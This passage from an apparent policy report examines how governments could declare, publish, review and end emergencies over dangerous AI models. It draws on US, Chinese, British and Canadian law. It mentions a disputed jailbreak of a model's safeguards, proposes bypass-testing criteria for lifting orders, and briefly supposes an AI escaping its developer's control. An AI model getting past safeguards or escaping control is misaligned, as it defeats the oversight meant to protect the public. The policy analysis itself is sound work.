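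A declaration about a foreign breakthrough should start with measures that make sense whether the United States should slow down or speed up its own AI development. Patching critical software, protecting model weights and testing foreign models all reduce the danger without committing the country to a race. If officials also want to speed up American development, they should have to justify that separately.

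### Five questions for the certifier

The certifier should ask five questions before accepting that a foreign breakthrough is an emergency. The table shows how officials might have answered them in the two earlier cases.

| Question | Missile gap, 1958 | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Have tests or direct observation confirmed the capability? | No, the forecast was about what Soviet industry could build | Yes for performance, since anyone could run the model; no for the full cost |
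| Does it give a usable military or cyber advantage? | Yes, if the missiles existed | No public evidence of one |
| How long would the lead last? | Several years, on the forecast | There was no lead |
| Which measure would change the outcome? | Better reconnaissance, and protecting American bombers | Chip controls might slow later models, but nothing could recall R1 |
| How will the rival read the declaration? | Probably as the start of a buildup | Possibly as a reason to depend less on American chips |

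If the only evidence is a benchmark score or a rival's announcement, the certifier should order tests or more intelligence gathering before approving anything expensive. When no one can test the model, the certifier should state separately how likely the model is to exist and, if it exists, how likely it is to have the claimed ability.

Before declaring an emergency over a rival's AI breakthrough, officials should describe a specific attack or military use that it makes possible and explain why current defenses would fail. A high score in mathematics or general knowledge does not show that a rival can disable a power grid. The rival may also lack the chips, trained operators or access to targets that it would need.

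American developers can help estimate how long the other country's lead will last by confidentially disclosing their unreleased models' results to the certifier. A six-month lead would end long before a new power plant opened, so building one would avert almost none of the loss, but emergency patching could help within weeks.

IEEPA lets a president restrict American funding, cloud services and other transactions. These restrictions could slow a rival's next model but do little about one that already works. The Foundation for American Innovation argued that chip controls had held back China's computing capacity, but that smugglers resold restricted chips there and Chinese companies rented them through data centers in third countries.

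A rival country may see a precautionary declaration as preparation for a conflict. After the supposed missile gap with the Soviet Union proved false, the United States kept building and deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Historians still debate how much America's lead pushed Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba in 1962. A rival that expects to lose access to chips or fears an attack might rush its own AI training and skip safety tests.

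The certifier can include this reaction in the alarm level. In the earlier example, a $5 billion measure that averted half of a $1 trillion loss was worth taking at a probability of 1%. If announcing the measure also has a 10% chance of provoking the rival into a response that costs $200 billion, the expected cost rises by $20 billion and the alarm level rises to 5%.

Officials may be able to avoid much of the harm a declaration could cause by taking defensive measures under ordinary law and contacting the rival government privately first. If they do declare an emergency, they should specify which measures are defensive and when each will end. They must also decide how much of their intelligence to reveal. President Eisenhower doubted the missile gap partly because of secret spy-plane photographs, but he did not publish them to settle the argument.

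## Deciding what to publish and what to classify

President Eisenhower's silence protected the spy flights but prolonged the public argument over the missile gap. Officials who declare an AI emergency would face a similar choice about much of their evidence.

### Reasons for secrecy and for openness

Some evidence is dangerous to publish. A precise account of how Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards would have shown other people how to do it, and the same technique might have worked on other companies' models. Evidence about a theft of model weights may come from an informant or an intercepted message, and the thieves would be more careful if they learned of it. Test results can also help competitors, which is the reason Anthropic gave for redacting parts of METR's review.

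Officials may also fear panic. Sociologists who study disasters have generally found that mass panic is rare, so this is a weak reason to hide a threat from people who could protect themselves. A rush to download a model is more plausible. If officials announced that they might restrict a model whose weights were public, many people would download them that day.

But secrecy makes an order hard to challenge in court, because a customer may not know which law it relies on. Publishing lets outside experts catch mistakes. Katie Moussouris could question the importance of Amazon's finding in June only because she had read the report. Publishing also lets people help with a danger, since a hospital won't patch a flaw it hasn't heard about and a rival developer won't check its own model for the same weakness.

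Secrecy helps a government hide abuse, but it also makes honest decisions harder to defend. After the June order, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said it was hard to tell whether the government was worried about safety or trying to crush a company it disliked.

The case for secrecy is strong for a working exploit and very weak for the name of a statute. Officials should therefore decide item by item rather than classify a whole order because one paragraph is dangerous.

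### What the law already makes public

A president cannot declare a wholly secret emergency under the National Emergencies Act, because the proclamation and any later executive order naming the powers to be used must appear in the Federal Register. But some orders issued during a public emergency can be secret, because Section 1641 of Title 50 requires the president to send Congress the significant ones "under means to assure confidentiality where appropriate."

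Officials can keep even more secret under other laws, such as the one that lets them file sealed petitions to seize a financial company. "Is informed" letters are also confidential by design, as Harvard Law Review explains, and the public could read the one sent to Anthropic only because Bloomberg published it.

Publication let lawyers see how poorly the cited regulation fitted the order, and a customer sued a week later. None of this helped anyone get past a model's safeguards. But the public shouldn't have to depend on leaks, because a leaker might just as easily release the dangerous parts.

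### The classified benchmark and the unpublished framework

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is the official text of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2. The order directs officials to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The NSA's director decides which models meet that threshold, after consulting other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate."

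The order also called for a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners," and help choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. The framework is therefore not an emergency power, but officials judging an emergency would probably start from the same tests and threshold.

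The order classifies the testing process but does not require the framework itself to be secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on August 3 that the framework was complete and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. When asked about publishing it, a White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

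The secrecy affects companies unequally. Developers that have read the framework can plan releases around it, while others must guess whether their next model will be covered. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and a left-right coalition wanted the framework published. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* pointed out that most employees at the leading labs lack security clearances too, so many of the people who have to follow classified rules might not be allowed to read them.

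### What the government refused to release

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on September 1. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says the group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government relied on. The government soon sent 132 pages, but Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) says they revealed the framework only "very partly."

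On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 further records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with the group. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of the records, which gives a reason for withholding each one. The last column below contains suggestions for what officials could have released instead.

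| Record | Government's grounds | What officials could publish |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, seven pages | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, internal deliberations | What developers agree to do, the deadlines, and the general kind of ability covered |
| A draft executive order discussing legal authority, seven pages | Internal deliberations and legal advice | A short statement of the legal authority |
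| 28 messages to AI labs naming trusted partners, 46 pages | National security, the same cybersecurity law, confidential business information | The number of partners and the criteria for choosing them |

The government said it could not separate out any part for release. Its case for secrecy is most convincing for the partners' names, which it took from companies' confidential customer lists. A hacker seeking early access to a powerful model could also use those names to look for the partner with the worst security. The case is weaker for the framework, because OpenAI publishes its own thresholds for hacking ability without revealing its test questions.

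The national security ground is also hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. That exemption covers only properly classified records, yet the official was explaining why the White House would not publish *unclassified* material. Perhaps the framework has some classified passages, or officials classified it later. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of the government's grounds.

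### The critics' case

*The Many Open Questions* (Adam Conner, 2026), a Lawfare commentary, says that because the framework is unpublished, it is unclear which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), so the two articles are not independent criticisms.

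Conner argues that the June order turned a voluntary program into an implicit threat. OpenAI agreed two weeks later to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and he thinks it had noticed what happened to Anthropic. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he objects that outsiders cannot tell whether it was legitimate. He warns that under secret rules, officials could give one political party's national committee early access to a model before an election and refuse the other. He wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever an administration restricts a model, whatever law it uses.

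The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses more on technical mistakes. The NSA helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, so no outside body is responsible for catching errors. The federation proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments in secret, and that the government's standards institute publish criteria for trusted partners.

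This proposal would allow outside checking while keeping the benchmark secret so that developers couldn't train their models on the questions. The research centers don't depend on AI developers for money. But the ones the federation names already work under Defense Department contracts, and the NSA is part of that department, so they would be less independent of the government than of the companies.

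A columnist at Semafor offers a more charitable explanation. He thinks officials have little to hide yet, because methods for testing frontier models are still immature. He agrees, though, that secrecy does not inspire confidence, and notes that the government doesn't approve drugs or test car safety by secret methods. Immature methods would be a good reason to label the framework provisional but a poor reason to withhold it, since outside experts could help improve them.

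### Three ways to combine secrecy with oversight

One approach is to publish the order with redactions and explain them. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would require the commerce secretary to publish every final emergency order, every renewal and every decision to lift an order. The secretary could redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, among other things, but would have to describe the kind of material removed and justify removing it. The copy sent to Congress would be unclassified as far as practicable, with a classified annex if necessary. Congress handles the intelligence budget similarly. In one explanatory statement, the intelligence committees published what they could about an intelligence law and put the funding details in a classified annex.

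The bill does not ensure that the public is informed at the start of an emergency, when people most need information. It does not require the secretary to publish provisional orders, which can last 45 days. If the secretary lifted one early, that decision would become public, but if the order lapsed, the public might never see anything official about it. The bill also sets no deadline for publishing final orders.

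The developer's hearing creates another problem. The secretary must share all the information behind the order, and Section 8 makes no exception for classified evidence. Officials might leave good intelligence out of their case to avoid showing it to the company. Criminal courts partly solve this by letting a judge approve an unclassified summary in place of the secret document. An AI law could do the same, and let lawyers with security clearances see the original.

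Covert action law allows much more secrecy. Before the CIA secretly intervenes in another country, the president must approve a written finding that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The president normally reports the finding to the two congressional intelligence committees. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit the report to eight members of Congress: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each committee.

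Notifying so few people is a weak check because they cannot veto the operation and can't easily seek outside advice or warn the public. Giving more people secret access doesn't remove this limit. In a speech about the military buildup against Venezuela, one senator who had read a classified legal opinion called it "woefully unconvincing," but said its classification prevented any public discussion of it.

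Covert notice would also not work for most AI orders, because customers would see that a model had gone offline. It would suit an operation to recover stolen weights from a foreign server, because the thieves must not learn of it in advance. Officials could keep that operation secret and still publish any restriction they placed on an American developer.

The third approach is to publish later, by a date fixed in advance. American stock market rules work this way for cyberattacks. A listed company generally has four business days to disclose a serious attack after deciding that it matters to investors. The attorney general can delay disclosure for up to 30 days by finding that it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and needs a new finding to extend the delay. Delay suits AI flaws because a dangerous secret may become harmless once the developer has fixed the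 problem. It is poorly suited to dangerous biological methods because the human body's vulnerabilities can't be patched like software.

For AI orders, I would combine the first and third approaches by publishing a redacted order at once, giving the committees the classified annex, and setting a date for reviewing each redaction. I would reserve secret notice to a few leaders for operations that publicity would defeat.

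### The unnamed advisers of 2009

Even when the evidence must stay secret, officials can often name the people who judged it. During the H1N1 influenza pandemic, the WHO withheld the names of most members of its emergency committee to protect them from outside pressure. Governments were spending heavily on vaccines, and critics suspected that the advisers had ties to drug companies. The WHO published the names in August 2010, after declaring the pandemic over.

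The WHO normally withheld advisers' names until a meeting ended. This worked for committees that met for a day, but the H1N1 committee served for more than a year. An independent review, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the study of the 1976 swine flu campaign, was published in 2011. The reviewers found no evidence of wrongdoing, but concluded that withholding the names had made people suspect that the WHO had something to hide. The WHO now publishes the names of its emergency committee members and a summary of their declared interests.

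An AI certifying body should publish its members' names and financial interests from the start. Testers who work undercover for intelligence agencies may need an exception, but they should not vote on findings. Publicity could expose members to lobbying or threats, and the government would have to protect them. Secrecy would not solve this, because large developers would probably still learn who was testing their models, even though the public would not.

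### A minimum public statement

Every emergency order should come with a short public statement answering six questions. The table shows what officials could have published about the June order.

| Question | What the statement could have included | What officials could have withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | The names of intelligence officers who supplied evidence |
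| Under what power? | The statute on interim export controls and the military-intelligence regulation | Nothing |
| What kind of threat? | Foreign military intelligence might obtain models that help with hacking | The jailbreak technique, any suspected organization, and how officials learned of it |
| What is restricted? | Foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nothing |
| Until when? | An end date and the conditions for lifting the order sooner | Details of those conditions that would reveal a flaw |
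| How can someone challenge it? | Where to object, by what deadline, and which court can hear a case | Nothing |

Officials would have struggled with the last answer, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual rules on court review. Having to publish it would at least have made the problem obvious.

The statement need not slow an emergency response. The FRONTIER Act already requires every order, including a provisional one, to contain most of this information. Congress could also require each order to explain how to challenge it, and require the secretary to publish a summary within 24 hours. It could allow a delay of up to a week if publication would make the threat worse, for example by warning thieves before a raid. Someone outside the secretary's department should have to approve the delay, and the statement should be published automatically when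 the delay ends.

The statement would also commit officials to a reason. In June, the reason for the order in the letter differed from the one White House adviser David Sacks gave, and both could have been genuine. But a developer trying to get an order lifted and a judge reviewing it both need to know which problem the order is meant to address.

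## Reviewing and ending a declared emergency

A published end date does little to limit an emergency if the official who declared it can keep postponing that date. Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency expires after a year unless the president publishes a brief notice continuing it and sends the notice to Congress.

On November 3, 2026, President Trump continued the oldest national emergency in force, which Jimmy Carter declared 47 years earlier, in November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis. In the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026), Trump gave two reasons: relations with Iran have not returned to normal, and the two countries are still carrying out agreements from January 1981, the month Iran released the hostages.

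The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* reports 48 national emergencies in force. There were four when Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976. Other counts of the current total differ slightly, partly because the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists several that no president seems to have continued or ended, including one for the 2009 flu pandemic.

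### Why emergencies rarely end

Congress meant renewal to be the exception, but Goitein (2024) calculated in testimony to a Senate committee that emergencies had lasted close to a decade on average. Congress skipped its six-monthly reviews for about four decades, and the executive branch stopped sending most of the required spending reports more than 20 years ago.

Congress could originally end an emergency by a simple majority in both chambers, without the president's signature. The Supreme Court's 1983 ruling in *INS v. Chadha* removed that option, and in 1985 Congress amended the emergency law so that a resolution ending an emergency goes to the president, who may veto it. Ending an emergency against the president's will now in effect takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so if all 100 senators vote, 34 of them can keep the emergency in force even if the rest of Congress votes to end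 it.

Congress voted twice in 2019 to end the border wall emergency. Trump vetoed both resolutions, and both attempts to override him failed. The emergency ended only when President Biden terminated it on his first day in office, and Trump reinstated it four years later. In 2023 Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency, the first it had terminated under the National Emergencies Act. Biden signed that resolution, which ended the emergency a month before the date he had already promised to end it.

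A president can also use an old emergency for new purposes. Zhang (2026), in *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, reported the latest extension of the emergency declared after the September 11 attacks. According to Goitein, President George W. Bush relied on it to call up reservists for the Iraq War, and Trump used it in 2017 to address a shortage of Air Force pilots. A president could likewise use powers from an AI emergency declared over one model long after everyone had stopped using that model.

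### The ARTICLE ONE Act

Under the ARTICLE ONE Act, a proposed reform, an emergency would end after 30 days unless Congress approved it. Any member could force a vote, and senators could not filibuster it. Approval would last up to a year, and each renewal would need another vote. A president would need a majority in both chambers to continue an emergency, whereas today the support of one-third of one chamber is enough.

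The idea has support in both parties. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* (2026) reports that the bill cleared House and Senate committees in December 2024 with one vote against it, but that nobody had reintroduced it in the current Congress by May. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Somin (2026) urged Congress to start limiting these powers. EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) summarizes his plan with Joshua Braver, which includes short expiry periods, congressional approval, and closer review by judges. In *One Emergency After Another*, Diamond (2026) expects Trump to veto any such bill.

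The main objection to requiring congressional approval after 30 days is that Congress may be too slow or too divided. Members might be away when the 30 days run out, or the opposing party might withhold approval to win something unrelated. Goitein answers that Congress can move quickly in a real crisis, noting that it passed the USA PATRIOT Act, a 342-page law, within weeks of September 11. But everyone had seen those attacks, while an AI emergency might rest on secret test results that members would have to decide whether to believe. Moving that quickly is also risky, since few people can read 342 pages carefully in that time.

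A Congress controlled by the president's party is as much of a problem as a divided one. No Republican senator voted to end Trump's energy emergency in 2025, so requiring a congressional vote would probably have changed nothing. A required vote would restrain a president mainly when the other party controlled at least one chamber.

Many versions of the reform also exempt emergencies that rely only on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, because Congress is reluctant to vote on dozens of routine sanctions programs. A president worried about a foreign AI model would probably use that law. Goitein suggests letting Congress approve sanctions programs as a package, with the option to remove individual ones, but an AI emergency should get its own vote.

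### Opioids and governors: two opposite failures

The health department first determined that the opioid crisis was a public health emergency in October 2017. Each determination lasts 90 days, and by the spring of 2025 health secretaries had renewed it about 30 times. They kept renewing it as opioid overdose deaths rose from about 47,600 in 2017 to about 82,000 in 2022, then fell to roughly 55,000 in 2024. The determination set no number of deaths at which it would end. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office found that the government had used only three of the 17 powers available. Because the powers are mild, the repeated renewals probably did little damage, but repeatedly renewing an order that kept a model offline would do much more.

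Schwab, in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, counts 16 states, with about 43% of the country's population, where legislatures reduced governors' emergency powers after COVID-19. Some of the new laws end declarations after as little as ten days, and others forbid particular measures, such as closing businesses or restricting religious gatherings. In Kentucky, a governor's disaster orders lapse after 30 days unless the part-time legislature extends them. Schwab describes a hypothetical case in which tornadoes breach a dam there and the recovery stalls because lawmakers do not return in time to extend the orders.

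He served as Pennsylvania's general counsel, so he is not a neutral observer, and he leaves it to future research to test whether the new limits have made emergency responses worse. His alternative is still a good one. A long emergency would automatically bring the legislature into session, and lawmakers could change a single order without ending the whole emergency. In an AI emergency, Congress could use that power to restore hospitals' access to a restricted model while keeping the ban on publishing its weights.

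### Why the end of the threat is the wrong test

An AI emergency would probably never end if ending it required the dangerous ability to disappear. Unlike an outbreak, which usually subsides, the ability stays in the model's weights. Nobody can recall copies that have spread, and other developers may catch up within months, as DeepSeek nearly did with OpenAI's o1.

Officials should ask whether the safeguards are adequate. These include protections around the model, such as filters, identity checks and security for the weights, and protections around possible targets, such as patched software and companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA.

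An order can also stop being useful while the danger continues. Once competitors release similar models, the $5 billion order in the earlier example might avert only 5% of the loss instead of half, which would raise the order's alarm level from 1% to 10%. Officials may then have to lift the order even though the danger has grown, and focus on defending the targets instead.

The cost also rises with time. If the $5 billion covers three weeks without the model, a full year would cost about $87 billion. For the same threat, the alarm level would rise from 1% to about 17%.

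### Exit criteria for two cases

Officials should write the exit criteria on the day the emergency begins, before they know which test result would suit them. The table gives draft criteria for two cases. The figures are illustrative, and the criteria depend on the independent technical body proposed earlier.

| | One unsafe model | An ability that is spreading |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Users can get past the safeguards of a model that writes cyberattacks | Several developers have such models, and anyone can download one of them |
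| Measure | An order blocking the model's hacking functions for unapproved users | A national declaration supporting urgent patching and limits on new releases |
| First review | Day 14 | Day 30, with a vote in Congress |
| Test for ending it | The known bypass and close variants fail in 300 attempts, and two separate teams find no new bypass in ten days | Power, water and hospital operators fix 95% of listed severe flaws within 14 days of a patch, two months running, and testers using the best downloadable model cannot take over a sample of their systems |
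| Other reason to end it | Public models already give the same help | The measures no longer reduce the expected harm |
| Who certifies the result | The head of the technical body | The head of the technical body and the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |
| Who must sign the ending | The commerce secretary, within 48 hours | The president, within seven days |
| If that person does not sign | The order ends anyway | The declaration ends anyway |
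| Last possible date | Day 45, unless Congress extends it by law | One year, with no new declaration on the same facts |

If testers made 300 independent attempts to bypass the single model and none succeeded, they could be fairly confident that the true success rate was below 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%.

Even a 1% success rate for attacks may be too high, because attackers can keep trying. Someone with 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer closed an account after five attempts, the chance would fall to about 5% per account. The test should therefore cover how often the filter works, how quickly the developer notices repeated attempts, and how easily a banned user can return. Anthropic's new filter in June had a success rate of more than 99%, but that does not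 by itself show how the model would hold up against a persistent attacker.

If someone steals the model's weights, filters on the developer's service no longer protect anyone from the thieves. Officials should then close the order and consider whether the situation qualifies as the second case.

The 14-day deadline in the patching test for a spreading ability could push operators into careless updates that can cause outages, so officials should count a flaw as fixed only if the system still works after the update. Biology would need different tests, such as whether DNA suppliers catch disguised orders for dangerous sequences. Those defenses could take years to build, which is too long to keep an emergency in force.

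### When to switch to ordinary regulation

Several bills would ban any national emergency from lasting more than five years. Goitein supports the idea because circumstances that have lasted that long are a "new normal" that ordinary law should address. Five years is far too long for an AI emergency, because developers would have replaced the models behind the original finding many times by then.

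A better sign is that officials want to apply the same measure to every new model. An emergency order can block one model until its developer fixes a flaw, but requiring tests of all models of that kind before release is regulation. A second renewal on much the same facts is another sign, because by then Congress has had time to act. In the second case in the table, the law could require the president to send Congress a draft bill by day 180 or explain why none is needed. That would leave about six months for committees and votes before the declaration ended.

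Passing a law should also close the emergency it replaces, which did not happen with the emergency over American investment in Chinese AI.

A firm deadline could lead Congress to make temporary powers permanent just to avoid a gap. Goitein acknowledges this risk and would put expiry dates in the new laws too. AI rules that expired after two or three years would give Congress a reason to check whether the tests still measured anything useful.

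### Expiry or continuation by default

Emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act expire by default, but in practice they continue because the president, who benefits from the powers, can renew them alone. Changing who must approve renewals would therefore matter more than shortening the period between them. The opioid emergency's 90-day limit led to more frequent renewals but did not end the emergency.

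An emergency that expires by mistake is usually easy to restore. The Brennan Center notes that a second Iran emergency, from 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because of the timing of the renewal notices. An emergency over foreign equipment in the electricity grid, declared in 2020, has no recorded renewal. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a new emergency over the grid on August 26. A president can issue a new declaration in a day, while ending an unwanted one can take two-thirds of Congress, which is a strong argument for letting emergencies expire.

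The exception for AI is a restriction on publishing model weights. If the restriction lapsed for a day, a developer could lawfully release a dangerous model, and a new order the next morning would come too late. The law could keep this one restriction in place for up to 30 days after the rest of the order expired, so that a judge or Congress had time to decide. To stop officials from using the extension as another form of renewal, the law should allow it only once for each model.

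## Fitting the criteria to other countries' emergency laws

Other countries already have some of the limits proposed here for the United States. British emergency regulations lapse within days unless Parliament approves them, and Canada defines a national emergency in detail. The European Union can restrict an AI model without declaring an emergency. China has named AI in its national emergency plan.

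### China: thresholds that come before the emergency

China's Emergency Response Law has four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response, and rebuilding. Officials issue warnings in four colors, from blue to red, and the law lists what they should do at the lower and higher levels. In the response phase, they can restrict the use of equipment and halt business activities that might spread the harm. Running an AI model could plausibly count as one of those activities.

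*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) traces how AI entered China's emergency response system. In February 2025 a new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In April President Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should set up systems for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response." In September a national standards committee issued guidelines for emergencies involving generative AI services, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

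Zhang and colleagues point out that China's existing AI rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security failures. Public-facing models must pass an assessment that includes whether they uphold "core socialist values." To prepare for catastrophes, they would attach capability thresholds to the first two phases. Each developer would announce in advance how it will test for dangerous capabilities, which results count as crossing a threshold, and what security measures will follow. It would then run the tests at set intervals. Zhang and colleagues compare this approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

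In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI released a voluntary Chinese framework that sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on a model's release or further development.

Crossing such a threshold triggers safeguards without anyone declaring an emergency, so a false alarm does little harm. But the proposal has the same weakness as American companies' frameworks, because developers would write the thresholds and run the tests themselves. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability, but it did not publish the results. Officials deciding in the third phase whether to shut a model down would need evidence checked by someone other than the developer.

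### The United Kingdom's 30-day limit

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the British government make temporary emergency regulations with almost the force of an act of Parliament. The act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption to communications, transport, health services or the supply of money, food or energy.

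Three conditions must also hold: the emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur; the regulations are necessary to prevent or control some part of it; and the need for them is urgent. Ministers also have to consider whether existing law would be too slow or too weak.

This definition depends on the damage, whatever its cause. If outages like those of November had seriously disrupted British transport and banking, ministers could have acted before learning whether AI was responsible. They would have found it much harder to act in a case like Fable 5 in June, because a disputed jailbreak does not show that serious damage is about to occur.

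The regulations lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. They also lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both Houses approve them. A British government therefore needs a majority in both Houses almost from the start, whereas an American president can keep an emergency going with the support of a third of one chamber. Since a government usually controls the House of Commons, the vote may be a weaker check than it looks. The procedure is also untested, as ministers did not use it even for COVID-19, when Parliament passed separate legislation.

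### The proposed power to shut down data centers

A minister could probably use such regulations to order a British data center to switch off, but the order might fail if the operator had no safe way to carry it out. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, tried to fix this with an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) would have required data centers used for AI to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular drills. It had 11 other sponsors, including Conservatives and a member of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru.

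The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- Something had compromised the security or operation of an important computer system.
- An AI system running in a data center had caused or contributed to the compromise.
- The compromise had a "reasonable likelihood" of contributing to large-scale disruption of essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

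This trigger requires both an incident and a forecast of harm, so a dangerous capability alone would not have been enough. A theft of model weights by human hackers would not have qualified either, since AI would not have caused it. The AI system also had to be available to many people in Britain or to essential services, which would have excluded an internal research model like the main one in the Hugging Face break-in.

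The amendment would have required the minister to report to Parliament within seven days, but it set no end date for a shutdown. It gave operators an express right to go to the High Court over enforcement steps, such as closing their premises, but not over the shutdown order itself.

The official record, Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), shows that the House of Commons debated Sobel's amendment on June 16, 2026. The House never voted on it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists three other amendments as the only ones that went to a vote that day, and all three failed. The bill then passed to the House of Lords.

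Members of the Lords took up the idea of an AI kill switch in September (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected it within days. The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government rejected the idea because blocking a model in Britain would do little if people could still use or build it elsewhere.

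That is a good argument against relying on a switch, but it does not cover every case. If an AI system in a British data center were attacking British hospitals, switching off the data center might stop it.

The British government's amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would let a minister order organizations such as power companies to stop using a supplier's services, wherever in the world the supplier is. The minister would have to conclude that the services could create a national security risk and that the order was necessary and proportionate. The minister could therefore remove a foreign model from essential British services without the developer's cooperation, but could not stop someone abroad from using the model to attack those services.

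The minister would first have to make regulations specifying which organizations can receive such orders. In urgent cases these regulations could take effect at once, but they would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them. Longer parliamentary breaks would not count toward the 28 days, so regulations made just before the summer recess could last for months without a vote.

According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the British government also proposed a clause in October that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever the companies are based. This would give a British certifier better evidence if foreign companies complied, but Britain would have little leverage over a company with no staff, assets or customers there.

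### Canada's strict definition in court

Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 has a much narrower test than the American one. A national emergency must be an "urgent and critical situation of a temporary nature" that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively. It must also either endanger Canadians' lives, health or safety on a scale beyond a province's capacity or authority, or seriously threaten the government's ability to protect the country's sovereignty and security.

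The act further defines each type of emergency. A "public order emergency" must arise from "threats to the security of Canada", a term whose definition the act borrows from the law governing the country's intelligence service. The relevant part covers serious violence against people or property for a political, religious or ideological purpose.

The government used the act for the first time on February 14, 2022. Truckers and others protesting COVID-19 rules had occupied central Ottawa for more than two weeks, and protesters had blocked several border crossings. Cabinet declared a public order emergency, banned certain gatherings and had banks freeze protesters' accounts. The House of Commons approved the declaration a week later, by 185 votes to 151. The government revoked it on February 23, before the Senate had voted.

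The act requires a public inquiry after every emergency. In February 2023 Paul Rouleau, the judge who led the inquiry, concluded that the government had met the threshold. He said he reached this view reluctantly and that reasonable people could disagree.

In January 2024 a Federal Court judge, Richard Mosley, ruled that Canada's 2022 emergency declaration was unreasonable because police in most places had managed the convoy protests under ordinary law, and because economic disruption did not amount to serious violence. He also found that some of the emergency measures violated constitutional rights. The Federal Court of Appeal dismissed the government's appeal in January 2026.

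The Canadian case shows that judges can review a declaration when the statute defines an emergency. The American court that heard the border wall case declined to review one, partly because Congress had provided no standard. But a strict definition did not stop Canada's cabinet from acting, and the first ruling came 23 months after the nine-day emergency, so an AI order would still need the judge's 24-hour check.

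Rouleau and the courts also reached different conclusions about the same emergency. Part of the dispute concerned who decides whether a threat exists. The intelligence service had assessed that the protests did not meet the definition in its own law, but cabinet relied on other information to find that they did. An AI statute could avoid this problem by specifying whether officials may act against the technical body's finding. In June, Anthropic and the Commerce Department had no such rule for deciding how much weight to give the government testers' view of Fable 5's safeguards.

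AI fits the Canadian categories awkwardly. An AI system that escaped its developer's control would have no political purpose in the usual sense, so it might not create a public order emergency. The escape could count as a public welfare emergency, which can arise from an accident. But the powers for that type cover matters such as evacuation, requisitioning property and distributing essential goods, and do not expressly include switching off a model.

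### The European Union's power without an emergency

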